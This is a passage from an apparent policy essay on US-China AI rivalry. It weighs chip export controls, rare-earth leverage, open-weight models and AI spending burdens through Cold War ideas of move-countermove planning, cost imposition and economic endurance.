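Chips are the clearest case. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with a bloc of the United States and its partners. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips (those below 7 nanometres) as Huawei and its Chinese manufacturing partner SMIC have at 7 nanometres. Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking many of them together, which uses about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power. China is much stronger in the older kinds of chip used in cars and robots, with 40% of world production in 2025, so a planner should probably treat those as a separate field.

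Rhodium Group estimates that China has lagged in frontier models by three to fourteen months since 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap was mainly in compute. Chinese laboratories compete from a weaker position by getting more out of each chip, for example with models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they process.

The two countries differ even more sharply in capital. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that at the start of January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. It describes the two countries as making different bets. American investors have put enormous sums into frontier AI, expecting it to raise productivity. China makes narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer services, and expects competition between firms to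 spread the gains. It has not tried to match American spending on data centres, though it may have had little choice, since it has so few advanced chips to put in them.

Both bets could go wrong. CSIS notes that, excluding data-centre equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, so a loss of faith in AI would hurt people well outside the technology industry. In China, subsidies draw in so many companies that they compete away one another's profits. Electric-vehicle makers' total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

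China has bet on adoption, but it isn't clear that it is ahead there. A 2024 survey found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% of working-age Chinese. Both findings could be right, because an organisation counts as a user of AI even if few of its staff use it.

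China's lead in electricity is easier to see. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), the written version of Chan's April testimony to Congress. China's inefficient AI chips offset part of that advantage.

CSIS counts about 2.03 million factory robots at work in China in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing every Chinese component would raise the cost of one version of Tesla's Optimus robot from $46,000 to $131,000. The United States is better placed in software. Chan says Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in autonomous driving, and he also rates American models for controlling robots very highly.

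The placement of engineers is more debatable. BCG, a consultancy, concluded in 2026 that talent and capital sustained the American lead in AI. But there are many Chinese researchers, and by Chan's account they made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. They may instead lack chips to experiment on. Researchers tend to go where the compute is, and a laboratory that can run few experiments also trains few experts. If so, part of the American lead in engineers results from the lead in chips.

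The lead in open-weight models has already changed hands, as the lead in tanks did during the Cold War. Meta's Llama models were the standard until Alibaba's Qwen overtook them. In 2025 Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American models for 31%. But developers earn little from models they give away, and some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

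Much of America's strength in chips comes from its allies. TSMC is Taiwanese, and two South Korean companies control about 85% of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China has no comparable group of partners, but it has less need for them, since Rhodium Group considers it the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly everything itself. China does well in countries outside both camps, where Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of all 5G radio equipment sales since 2018.

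Washington can also damage its own position with allies. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch. The discovery of a way around the model's safeguards had led to an abrupt export-control shutdown. Rhodium Group says this fed a backlash among middle powers, which worried about depending on a technology that others could switch off.

The logic of North and South implies that the United States should focus on chips and frontier models rather than try to match China in robots. But the parts of AI depend on one another, unlike aircraft and tanks, which could be bought separately. Robots need chips, and chip factories need minerals. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, so it can undermine American strength in chips without being good at making chips itself.

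### Three moves over chips

The American chip controls make a good test of the three-move method, because two of the moves have already happened.

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The restrictions fit the Pentagon's guidelines well as an opening move, because they used a lasting strength, the near-monopoly that American and allied companies hold on the best tools, against a Chinese weakness that would take many years to fix.

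China responded by putting more money into its own chip industry, including a national fund of $47.5 billion. Chan reports that by 2025 domestic companies had nearly 41% of the Chinese market for AI chips, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese laboratories also learned to do more with less compute and released their models openly.

Beijing also targeted American supplies. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium. In October 2025 it announced controls on magnets made anywhere in the world if they contained even tiny amounts of two rare earths from China, but it then postponed those rules for a year under a trade truce.

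In August 2026, Congress was considering a possible American counter-response, the MATCH Act. Under the bill, Washington would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted chipmaking machines in Chinese factories and supplying spare parts for them. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for these tools. Without maintenance, the machines would degrade and eventually fail. Rhodium Group expects that China could retaliate by withholding magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which toolmakers need.

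Marshall wanted planners to ask whether the United States would be better off at the end of the whole sequence. The answer depends largely on whose leverage fades first. Since spring 2024, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China have shrunk by about 3% a year, while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year. If the whole market moved at those rates, Chinese companies would overtake foreign ones in a little over three years. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average, according to the International Energy Agency.

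That is only a rough projection. It doesn't cover lithography, the step in which machines print circuits onto silicon and where Chinese toolmakers are weakest, and machines already installed will need servicing for years. Even so, American leverage over tools may well fade sooner than Chinese leverage over minerals.

Supporters of the MATCH Act can reasonably reply that this is a reason to use the leverage now. Opponents can say that Washington should secure its minerals first, because otherwise it would start a fight in which its own weakness lasts longer than its rival's. The opponents' argument seems better if the rivalry will run for decades, but it is much weaker if the next few years matter far more than later ones. Chan, like Ding, sees the same trade-off between the near term and the long term in the existing controls.

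This story is easy to tell in hindsight. A planner in 2022 could have foreseen that China would build up its own chip industry, since it was already trying to, but it would have been much harder to foresee that a chip shortage would help push Chinese laboratories into giving away good models. Andre found the same weakness in the Pentagon's planners, who were better at planning their own first moves than at anticipating a rival's response.

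### Do strengths in AI last fifteen years?

A strategy built on enduring strengths is less useful if no strength lasts. Rhodium Group writes that major shifts overturn the prevailing view of AI competition every few months, and it expected China to match Anthropic's Mythos within months.

Hardware can change quickly too. In 2015 China depended entirely on foreign suppliers for memory chips. By early 2026 one Chinese company, YMTC, had 13% of the world market for the type used for storage. A fifteen-year American plan that began in 2015 and relied on this weakness would have failed well before it ended.

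The Pentagon's own experience is hardly reassuring. In late 1987, its task force finished planning for a war against the Warsaw Pact, two years before communist rule in Eastern Europe began to collapse.

Long-term planning is still possible in AI because its parts change at very different speeds. Models become outdated within months, while mines take most of a decade to open. Assembly industries also move slowly. China's share of smartphone exports fell only from 50% in 2017 to 47% in 2023, despite a deliberate effort to shift production elsewhere. South Korean and American companies still make almost all high-bandwidth memory, even as China catches up in other kinds of memory. Planners can therefore set a different time horizon for each field and avoid basing a long-term plan on a lead in models. The initiative's guidelines also allowed for surprises by having planners keep a portfolio of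 options and choose among them as Soviet responses became clearer.

This reply seems right for the AI rivalry so far. It would fail if AI began to shorten the slow parts, for example by designing better chips or chipmaking tools. Nobody knows how far recursive self-improvement will spread beyond software, so it is hard to say which strengths will last.

### Can a state plan moves that companies make?

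The Competitive Strategies Office would have rejected most of the AI rivalry as a subject for study, because one of its rules was that the Pentagon had to be the principal actor in any strategy it considered. The Pentagon rarely has that role in AI, and companies often act against their government's strategy.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by making cheap Chinese models the default for its engineers. Airbnb uses Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, so American investors help finance China's side of the rivalry. Neither government could end all these ties without hurting its own companies.

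Governments can change the terms on which companies compete. The Chinese government reportedly told the country's phone networks to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases and more than 90% of their 5G purchases for Huawei and ZTE, which gave the two companies a huge protected market from which to expand abroad. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may export, and American officials at several levels of government decide how quickly a data centre can connect to the grid.

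The contrast with the Cold War is also smaller than it looks. Although the Pentagon was the principal actor in the 1980s, its own armed services defeated the plan. Any state has to work through organisations with their own interests, such as air forces or chipmakers.

According to the initiative's guidelines, the most effective strategy draws on an opponent's existing inclinations, because a response that suits the opponent's interests is easier to predict. The same applies to a government's own companies. American firms use Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, so Washington could, as Chan suggests, fund American open-weight models that are just as cheap. It could also try to deter companies from using Chinese models with sanctions or legal risk, but they would then have to pay more for the sake of national strategy, and many would look for ways to keep using the Chinese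 models.

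## Cost imposition: making the rival's effort more expensive than one's own

Cost imposition is action meant to burden a rival more than it burdens oneself. In *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, Ekman (2014) describes coming across the term as a US Air Force officer analysing fighter aircraft at the Pentagon. He was comparing two programmes, one of which was plainly better value, when a colleague objected that the other would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman did not understand the argument and could not answer it, so he gave way.

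The colleague may have been right, but checking would have required a comparison of two burdens, and those are hard to measure.

### The test

$$\text{cost ratio}=\frac{\text{rival's induced spending}\,/\,\text{rival's economy}}{\text{own spending}\,/\,\text{own economy}}$$

If the ratio is above 1, the rival carries the heavier burden. "Induced" spending is only what the rival spends because of the measure.

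In an invented example, state A has an economy of 1,000 and spends 10 on new bombers, a burden of 1%. State B has an economy of 500 and spends 15 on air defences, a burden of 3%. Comparing these burdens overstates A's success if B would have spent 9 of the 15 anyway and the other 6 also gives B a radar industry worth 5. In that case, A's bombers imposed a net cost of only 1 on B.

| What counts as B's cost | Amount | Share of B's economy | Ratio to A's 1% |
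|---|---|---|---|
| All of B's spending on air defence | 15 | 3% | 3 |
| Only the spending that A's bombers induced | 6 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Induced spending, less the value of the new industry | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2 |

In the last row A has lost, since its burden is five times B's. A satellite photograph of B's air defences would look the same in all three rows. The rows differ in what B would have done otherwise (the counterfactual) and in what B got for its money.

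A's own spending needs the same correction. If A bought only 2 units' worth of bombers to put pressure on B, and wanted the rest for other reasons, its extra burden is 0.2%, the same as B's.

Comparisons of defence burdens also depend on which forces an analyst counts. *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (Ekman 2015) reports that in 2012 the United States spent $646 billion on defence, or 4.2% of its economy, and China spent about $180 billion, or 2%. But American forces also have duties elsewhere in the world. One estimate assigned only $226 billion, or 1.5% of the American economy, to forces that the United States could use against China, which is a smaller share than China spent on defence.

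The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that shares of national income were the right measure. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), he imagined someone deciding whether to buy a hundred-dollar bulletproof vest against a five-cent bullet. Anyone who values his life would buy the vest, however large the difference in price. The useful question is whether the enemy should have bought the bullet. If it makes the target buy an expensive vest, the bullet was an excellent investment even though it hurt nobody.

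But the enemy gains only if the hundred dollars would otherwise have gone into the fight. A is safer if B pays for its air defences by building fewer missiles, but if B builds fewer flats instead, its citizens are worse off and A may have gained nothing. Schelling adds that a rival's loss counts fully as one's own gain only where the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, which he thought was rare even in war.

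The ratio is still a reasonable place to start because it compares each side's spending with its own economy, which avoids currency conversion. An article in Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, points out that both market exchange rates and rates adjusted for purchasing power have shortcomings in military comparisons. The article also recommends asking what each side must spend to maintain the current military balance. Otherwise an analyst can mistake a rival that is spending to get ahead for one that is spending to maintain the balance.

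The ratio of a rival's spending to one's own is not a useful measure of success when the rival gives up. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, describes two aims of cost imposition in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (2017). One is to steer a rival into wasteful activities, and the other is to convince its leaders that their goal is too expensive. A rival steered into waste spends a lot, but one convinced to give up may spend nothing, so the ratio can fall to zero even though the strategy has succeeded completely. Chip controls have both aims, which is one reason people disagree about how well they work.

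### Bombers and Soviet air defence

American bombers are the standard Cold War example. Ekman reports that in January 1966 McNamara used cost imposition as part of his case for buying them. The Soviet Union later fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of them useful only as interceptors. One appraisal that Ekman cites put Soviet spending on the missiles alone at $120 billion and asserted that American investment in bombers and stealth in the 1970s had "compelled" the Soviet Union to pay substantially more to guard its airspace.

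Three CSBA authors, led by Andrew Krepinevich, made a similar claim about the B-1 bomber. Foreign Policy's *CSBA Strategists Explain How a Weapon Can Help You Win* (2012) summarised their argument that the B-1 forced the Soviet military to invest in air defences "at the expense of offensive capabilities". If they are right, the bomber met Schelling's condition, because the money came out of weapons that threatened the United States.

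It is hard to work out how much of the $120 billion the bombers caused. Suppose the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, so that the missiles were as heavy a burden as $240 billion would have been for the United States. If bombers caused all of that spending, any bomber programme costing less than $240 billion passes the test, but the limit falls to $24 billion if they caused only a tenth of it.

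Nobody has established what share of Soviet spending on air defence was a response to American bombers. Some of it surely was, because a country that faced no bombers would hardly have built so many interceptors. But Loftus and Marshall had found older reasons for the Soviet attachment to air defence, and much of the spending would probably have gone ahead even if the American bomber force had been much smaller.

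The claim about the B-1 is narrower and harder to prove. The United States already had older bombers, so the B-1's supporters need to show what the new aircraft added to Soviet spending. Balzer's account of higher air defence spending in the 1980s is some evidence that it added something. The claim that this money came out of offensive weapons needs separate evidence. The earlier record casts doubt on it, since the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles by 1975 despite all its spending on air defence.

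Ekman also criticises histories of cost imposition more generally. They record mostly successes, their figures are incomplete, and it is sometimes doubtful whether anyone intended the result at the time. His example is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, which some historians credit with imposing heavy costs on Germany. Britain's rivals did halt their building programmes, and Germany had to redesign the Kiel Canal to fit the larger ships. But Britain retired 150 of its own ships that its naval reforms had made obsolete, and the new ships cost up to 30% more than their predecessors. At least one assessment found that the two countries had devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies.

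### What the Soviet documents show about Star Wars

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", is an even more famous example. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme of research into defences, some of them based in space, that could shoot down Soviet missiles. His admirers often argue that the Soviet Union could not afford to compete and so had to make concessions.

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, checked this story by reconstructing the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the official who described "a kind of internal arms race" in the Soviet defence industry. Kataev advised the Communist Party's secretary for that industry from 1974 to 1990, and his papers include copies of official documents and his own notes.

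At first the Soviet Union did very little in response to Reagan's plan. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that oversaw the defence industry met about 20 times and dealt with nothing linked to it. The large response came on 15 July 1985, when the leadership approved two packages of research and development. D-20 covered ground-based missile defence, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed such a defence, but did not commit to deploying one.

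On paper the Soviet effort was comparable in scale to the American one, but most of its projects were old. The government had approved the new missile defence system for Moscow, the core of D-20, in 1978. Skif, a space-based laser weapon in SK-1000, dated from 1976. SK-1000 also included virtually every Soviet launcher and satellite programme, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks that industry probably labelled these programmes anti-SDI to get more reliable access to resources.

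Podvig concludes that SDI and the Soviet response to it did not substantially increase the burden on the Soviet economy, although an outsider who added up the two packages would have thought SDI had imposed an enormous cost. The expensive projects needed no additional resources, and most of the others never got beyond the planning stage.

Some projects did speed up. Industry rushed a mock-up of the Skif spacecraft to the launch pad, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit in May 1987. Work on its successor had stopped by September. Soviet leaders had by then found a cheaper answer and were more interested in an arms control agreement.

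After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defence rather than copy it. Engineers proposed missiles that burned out faster, spun to spread the heat of a laser, or split into several rockets early in flight. Another programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the American satellites directly. Soviet estimates put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5% of D-20's and less than 1% of SK-1000's. The D-20 comparison is fairer because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space programme. Podvig (2013) applies the 5% figure to technical countermeasures in general.

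Podvig himself calls estimates of the cost of Soviet military programmes very unreliable, and he relies more on what the Soviet Union built and flew. Only three of the projects had reached flight tests by 1990. The Soviet Union never made the changes it had planned for its missile force, partly because it meant to make them only if arms control failed.

The small Soviet effort that SDI did induce also left Russia with something useful, a gliding warhead designed to evade American defences. It flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as part of its answer to a later American missile defence. The warhead is the equivalent of the "useful industry" in the invented example, and it makes SDI look even worse as a way of imposing costs.

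Mahnken makes another argument for SDI. In his account, the programme set off a debate among Soviet leaders. Those who wanted to compete in space weapons won at first, but lost credibility when they could not field any, and the leadership learned that it could not keep up. This effect need not have cost the Soviet Union much.

Mahnken and Podvig share much of their evidence, since Mahnken cites *The Dead Hand* by David Hoffman, who also discovered the Kataev papers. They agree that the space weapons programme stalled, but Podvig attributes the change mainly to arms control talks and confidence in cheap countermeasures. He argues that SDI made those talks harder by strengthening the Soviet officials who wanted a confrontation. He also finds that the efficiency of military spending became a prominent concern only around 1988, after the main decisions about SDI.

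His case is strong on money but less conclusive on politics, since leaders can lose faith in a programme without writing down why. Still, anyone who claims that SDI worked by forcing ruinous spending has to explain why so few of the expensive projects were new.

### Predicting the reply

American supporters of SDI expected it to discourage the Soviet Union from investing in ballistic missiles, but the Soviets started new programmes to get missiles through the defence. Ekman lists predicting the rival's response correctly and accounting accurately among the main requirements for success, and SDI did badly on both.

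A rival can also decline to respond. When Ekman wrote, American submarines were far superior to China's and would have mattered greatly in a war, yet China was making no major investment in hunting them. He warns that if the rival does not think it is competing in an area, the state that moves first bears the whole cost. A response may also make both sides less safe. In the mid-1960s McNamara decided to arm some American missiles with several warheads each to counter the defences he expected the Soviet Union to build. That gave both countries a reason to strike first in a crisis, a problem that took more than 30 years to undo.

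Mahnken tells planners to design a strategy for one particular rival, which has limited resources and organisations with their own preferences. Planners need enough information to see whether the strategy is working, and they should choose when to act as well as what to do. At a 2014 workshop described in CNAS (2014), he added that they must be able to adjust or reverse a measure as others react. Ekman likewise warns against spending more on the original move after the rival has responded unexpectedly.

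The safest way to predict a rival's reply is to study its habits, as Loftus and Marshall did, but the most predictable replies tend to be the ones that a cost-imposing measure did least to cause. A rival that has always spent heavily on air defence, for example, will probably go on doing so whether or not anyone builds a bomber.

The bombers were likely to succeed, but how much they achieved is unknown. A response that broke with the rival's habits would be stronger evidence that a measure had an effect, but few planners would have predicted one.

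### Chip controls

The American controls on chips and chipmaking tools are the largest attempt at cost imposition in the AI rivalry, although Washington also wants to deny China the chips as an end in itself. The ratio of China's costs to America's depends almost entirely on which costs one counts.

The American economy is roughly $30 trillion and the Chinese economy roughly $20 trillion. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, the company expected to lose $5.5 billion, or about 0.018% of the American economy. China's chip fund is $47.5 billion, or about 0.24% of the Chinese economy. Relative to the size of each economy, the Chinese figure is about 13 times the American one, which by this measure makes the controls a major success.

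But the fund will not spend all its money in one year. Spread over ten years, it costs China about 0.024% of its economy annually. Huang expected the Chinese market to reach about $50 billion within a few years. If the United States lost all of that, the annual cost would be about 0.17% of its economy, and the ratio of China's cost to America's would fall to about one seventh.

Neither sum is a fair estimate. Huang had reason to give a large figure, and lost sales cost the United States less than their full value if Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere. The fund also leaves out most of the burden that the controls place on China, such as the extra electricity that Huawei's clusters use and the experiments that laboratories cannot run for lack of chips, none of which appears in a government budget.

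The costs have also shifted over time. When the controls began in 2022, China had no good substitute for the best chips, and American companies could still sell weaker ones there. As Washington restricted those too, American losses grew and Chinese companies took over more of the market, holding nearly 41% of it by 2025.

The controls very probably sped up Chinese substitution among buyers. Despite years of state funding for Chinese chips, customers evidently preferred Nvidia while they could get it. It is less clear how much the controls have sped up manufacturing. The 41% share doesn't show this, because a Chinese company's share rises when its foreign competitor has to leave, even if its own factories produce no more than before.

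The evidence on manufacturing is mixed. Chinese toolmakers' sales are growing fast, and the controls gave Chinese factories a reason to buy from them. In the estimate Anthropic cites, however, Huawei's computing output halves relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027, which could happen even if Huawei is growing quickly.

Nobody knows how large China's chip industry would be without the controls. If Beijing would have built most of it anyway, the controls caused little of the spending and little of the industry that results. This uncertainty applies both to critics' claim that the controls created a Chinese competitor and to supporters' claim that China was always going to build one. If the critics are right, the controls cost China more now but benefit it more later.

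### Rare earths

China, in turn, imposes costs on its rival through its controls on minerals. In October 2025 Beijing announced rules on rare-earth magnets, which it then postponed under a trade truce. The rules show how little such a move can cost the government that makes it.

A postponed rule costs China almost no sales, but American companies and their governments still have to prepare for it. They can hold stockpiles, redesign products or open mines outside China, which takes about eight years per mine on average. If the threat alone leads them to spend heavily on these measures, their costs could vastly exceed China's.

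The added effect of the October announcement is uncertain, because China's 2023 restrictions on gallium and germanium had already given buyers a reason to look elsewhere, and some governments might have backed new mines without either measure. A mine that produces at twice the Chinese price is a poor business in normal times but useful insurance. Each new mine also permanently weakens China's threat, just as each new Chinese tool factory weakens America's.

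The magnet rules may have benefited Beijing in a way that the ratio does not measure. Schelling noted that a side can use the threat of economic harm to extort concessions. If Beijing wanted a better truce, the rules should be judged by what Washington gave up to get the postponement, and it would matter little whether any American company ever paid for a new mine.

### Cheap open-weight models

Chinese laboratories impose another kind of cost when they release good models that anyone can download. American laboratories then have to compete with models that are nearly free, as they already do for Coinbase's business.

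But the money an American laboratory loses on such a customer stays with the customer. Both are American, so much of the loss cancels out in the total burden on the American economy. The country may even gain if lower prices lead more companies to use AI. Schelling discussed a similar problem from the other side, where costs meant for an enemy's forces fall on its civilians instead.

American laboratories' research may still suffer. They need revenue, or investors who expect it, to pay for the next generation of models. If cheap Chinese competitors hold prices down, the American laboratories may train smaller models or train them later. This should worry anyone who thinks that the best model decides the contest, though someone who thinks that wide use decides it might welcome the low prices.

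It is also unclear how far Chinese models have lowered American prices. American laboratories compete with one another, and running a model of a given quality would have become cheaper even without Alibaba or DeepSeek. Giving models away also costs the Chinese developers money, and some now require large users to obtain licences, which suggests that they want to be paid.

It is also doubtful that anyone planned this as cost imposition. American chip controls helped push Chinese laboratories towards efficient, open models. If those models now hurt American laboratories, part of the damage is a cost of the controls to the United States, and neither of the sums above included it.

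### What a two-year delay is worth

Whether a chip control benefits the United States can depend on the period over which it is judged. Suppose that a control delays China by two years, and that each year of delay is worth 10 units to the United States. Suppose also that from the sixth year on, the United States loses 2 units a year in sales and leverage because of China's new chip industry. The United States is then 20 units ahead after five years, even after fifteen, and 30 behind after thirty.

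A threshold changes the calculation, because what happens after one side has won hardly matters. Mahnken thinks cost-imposing strategies should help "frustrate and delay" rivals trying to acquire dangerous capabilities. If the threshold falls within the two years of delay, and the delay decides who crosses it, almost any expense is justified. On the Marathon view, the same two years are a modest gain at the start of a very long contest.

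The two camps can agree on every fact about Chinese chip factories and still disagree about the controls. But believing in a threshold is not enough to justify the controls. Someone who holds the Sprint view also needs an estimate of when the threshold will be reached. If it is twelve years away, China may reach it with its own chips and tools, and Washington will have used up its leverage too early.

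The Marathon view depends on its own assumption, that the value of a delay fades. Anthropic expects a lead in AI to compound. If Anthropic is right, two years gained now could be worth more in year ten than in year three, and the controls might be worthwhile even without any threshold.

The effect of cheap open-weight models also depends on the time horizon. Over two or three years, they could reduce the American laboratories' revenue and slow their work just when a threshold was near. But the habits and products that American companies build on these models may matter more over twenty years than one delayed training run.

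With rare earths, a short planning horizon favours China. A government that expects the threshold within eight years has little reason to pay for a mine that will take nine years to open. It would do better to buy magnets now and store them.

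## Endurance: money, power, people and consent

Placing burdens on a rival achieves little unless there is a limit to what the rival can or will keep bearing. Each side in a long rivalry has such a limit, though neither knows exactly where its own is.

Marshall thought the limit depended on will as well as money. In a letter from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) to the staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, he described burden as a nation's "ability and willingness" to sustain its defence spending over a long period. He distinguished it from the size of a military effort, which an analyst has to measure in a common unit such as dollars. Burden depends on a country's own economy and prices, so a Soviet programme could look large in dollars but put little strain on the Soviet economy, or the reverse.

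### The arithmetic of a rising burden

When spending grows faster than the economy, its share of the economy rises by the same factor every year. The time until that share reaches a ceiling is

$$\text{years}=\frac{\ln(\text{ceiling}/\text{start})}{\ln\big((1+\text{spending growth})/(1+\text{economic growth})\big)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country spends 2% of its economy on a rivalry and will not spend more than 5%. If that spending grows by 30% a year and the economy by 5%, the share spent on the rivalry grows by a factor of 1.30/1.05, or about 1.24, each year. It reaches 4.7% after four years and the 5% limit after about 4.3 years.

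Raising the ceiling from 5% to 8% gains a country only 2.2 more years. Slowing spending growth helps much more. If spending grew 15% a year, the burden would take ten years to reach the 5% ceiling. If spending grows no faster than the economy, the burden never reaches it.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats the ceiling as fixed. A war can suddenly raise the ceiling, and a recession or an election can lower it.

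### The dispute over the Soviet burden

Until the mid-1970s the CIA put Soviet defence spending at 6–8% of gross national product (GNP). Marshall wrote in his letter that 10–20% was more likely. He thought the official figures missed much of what the Soviet Union gave its armed forces. The best scientists went to military research, and their pay only partly reflected their quality. Conscripts earned almost nothing. Between 75,000 and 100,000 instructors gave young people military training that was outside the defence budget and partly funded by lotteries and membership dues.

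In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet GNP spent on defence, to 11–13%. Its analysts had concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than they had assumed, so the same weapons cost more roubles. The revision therefore raised the estimated burden on the Soviet economy more than the estimated size of Soviet forces. In dollar terms, the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* put the Soviet military effort in 1974 at $93 billion, about 20% above the American effort.

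Later estimates were higher. In 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency agreed that Soviet military spending had risen from 12–14% of GNP in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The American figure was 6.7%.

For the burden to rise from 13% to 16% in ten years, defence spending has to outgrow the economy by about two percentage points a year. But Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites later CIA calculations in which Soviet defence spending grew by 2.5% a year in the 1970s and the economy by 2.7%. Different price bases may explain part of the discrepancy. If weapons rose in price faster than other goods, for instance, their share of the economy would have risen even if the forces themselves had not grown faster.

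Small differences of this kind have large effects on a forecast. In 1978 the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put the long-term growth of Soviet defence spending at 4–5% a year. If defence spending grew by 4.5% a year and the economy by 2.7%, defence's share of the economy would take about 29 years to rise from 12% to 20%. If defence spending grew by 2.5% instead, its share would never reach 20%, because the economy would be growing faster.

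### Did the burden bring the Soviet Union down?

The political scientist William Wohlforth and his co-authors argue that economic decline was the main reason Mikhail Gorbachev retreated from the Cold War in the late 1980s. They say the Soviet economy did well until the mid-1970s, and that leaders took several years to see how bad things had become. The Cold War historian Mark Kramer disputes this timing. He points out that Politburo transcripts from 1980 are already full of worry about Soviet power, yet none of the leaders before Gorbachev considered reforms like his.

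Trachtenberg replies to Kramer that the retreat had begun before Gorbachev. In December 1981, as the Polish government was losing control, Yuri Andropov told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity", the opposition movement. Andropov feared Western economic sanctions and wanted the leadership to be "concerned above all with our own country". This is strong evidence that economic weakness was restraining Soviet policy by then.

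This evidence is much weaker support for the claim that defence spending caused the Soviet economy's weakness. Trachtenberg dates the economic trouble to the late 1960s. If the later CIA figures are right, the military share of the economy barely changed over the following decade, so a growing burden can't explain why growth slowed. A consistently high burden could still have done damage, especially if the armed forces took the best scientists year after year, but the figures don't show how much. They do make it hard to believe the popular story that an accelerating arms race bankrupted the Soviet Union, and the record of the Strategic Defense Initiative also counts against it.

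A roughly constant military burden can become harder to bear when economic growth slows. In a fast-growing economy, a government can buy more weapons and more housing in the same year. With slower growth, it has to give up some of one to buy more of the other. The maximum burden the Soviet Union could sustain may have fallen to the level it was already carrying.

### What the two countries spend on AI

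Goldman Sachs expects AI capital spending, which goes largely on data centres and their chips, to rise from 1.8% of the American economy in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5%. If 5% is the ceiling, the formula puts AI spending at that level about three years after 2026, assuming its share of the economy keeps growing at the rate forecast for 2027. The time is about seven years if the share follows the forecast to 2028 and then keeps growing at that year's slower rate. But 5% is only the highest peak in earlier booms, and AI spending could pass it or stall well below it.

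Companies announce larger totals. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) gives Goldman's figure for American AI investment as $581 billion. The company totals include things such as Amazon's warehouses and data centres abroad, so dividing them by American GDP overstates the national burden of AI.

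Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, estimates that China spends about 0.4% of its GDP on data centres, compared with about 2% for American AI spending. The estimate is rough, and the two categories may not match. Aberdeen Investments puts spending since 2022 at $67 billion for Chinese technology firms and more than $865 billion for American ones, but warns that state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms do part of China's building. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is easy to undercount because it is not listed on a stock exchange. If China spends twice the estimated 0.4%, American spending relative to GDP is two and a half times China's instead of five times.

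Individual companies look much more alike. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* compares Google with Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running costs and capital spending.

| July–September 2026 | Google | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | over $50 billion | 81.4 billion yuan (about $11 billion) |
| As a share of revenue | about 40% | about 40% |
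| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −69 billion yuan (about −$10 billion) |

Tencent's cash outflow was as large as Google's even though Tencent spent less than a quarter as much, partly because it paid for computing power in advance. AI is thus a small burden on the Chinese economy as a whole but a large one on the companies paying for it, which could run short of money long before the country does. The Chinese government could then cover some of the cost, but AI would have to compete with its other priorities.

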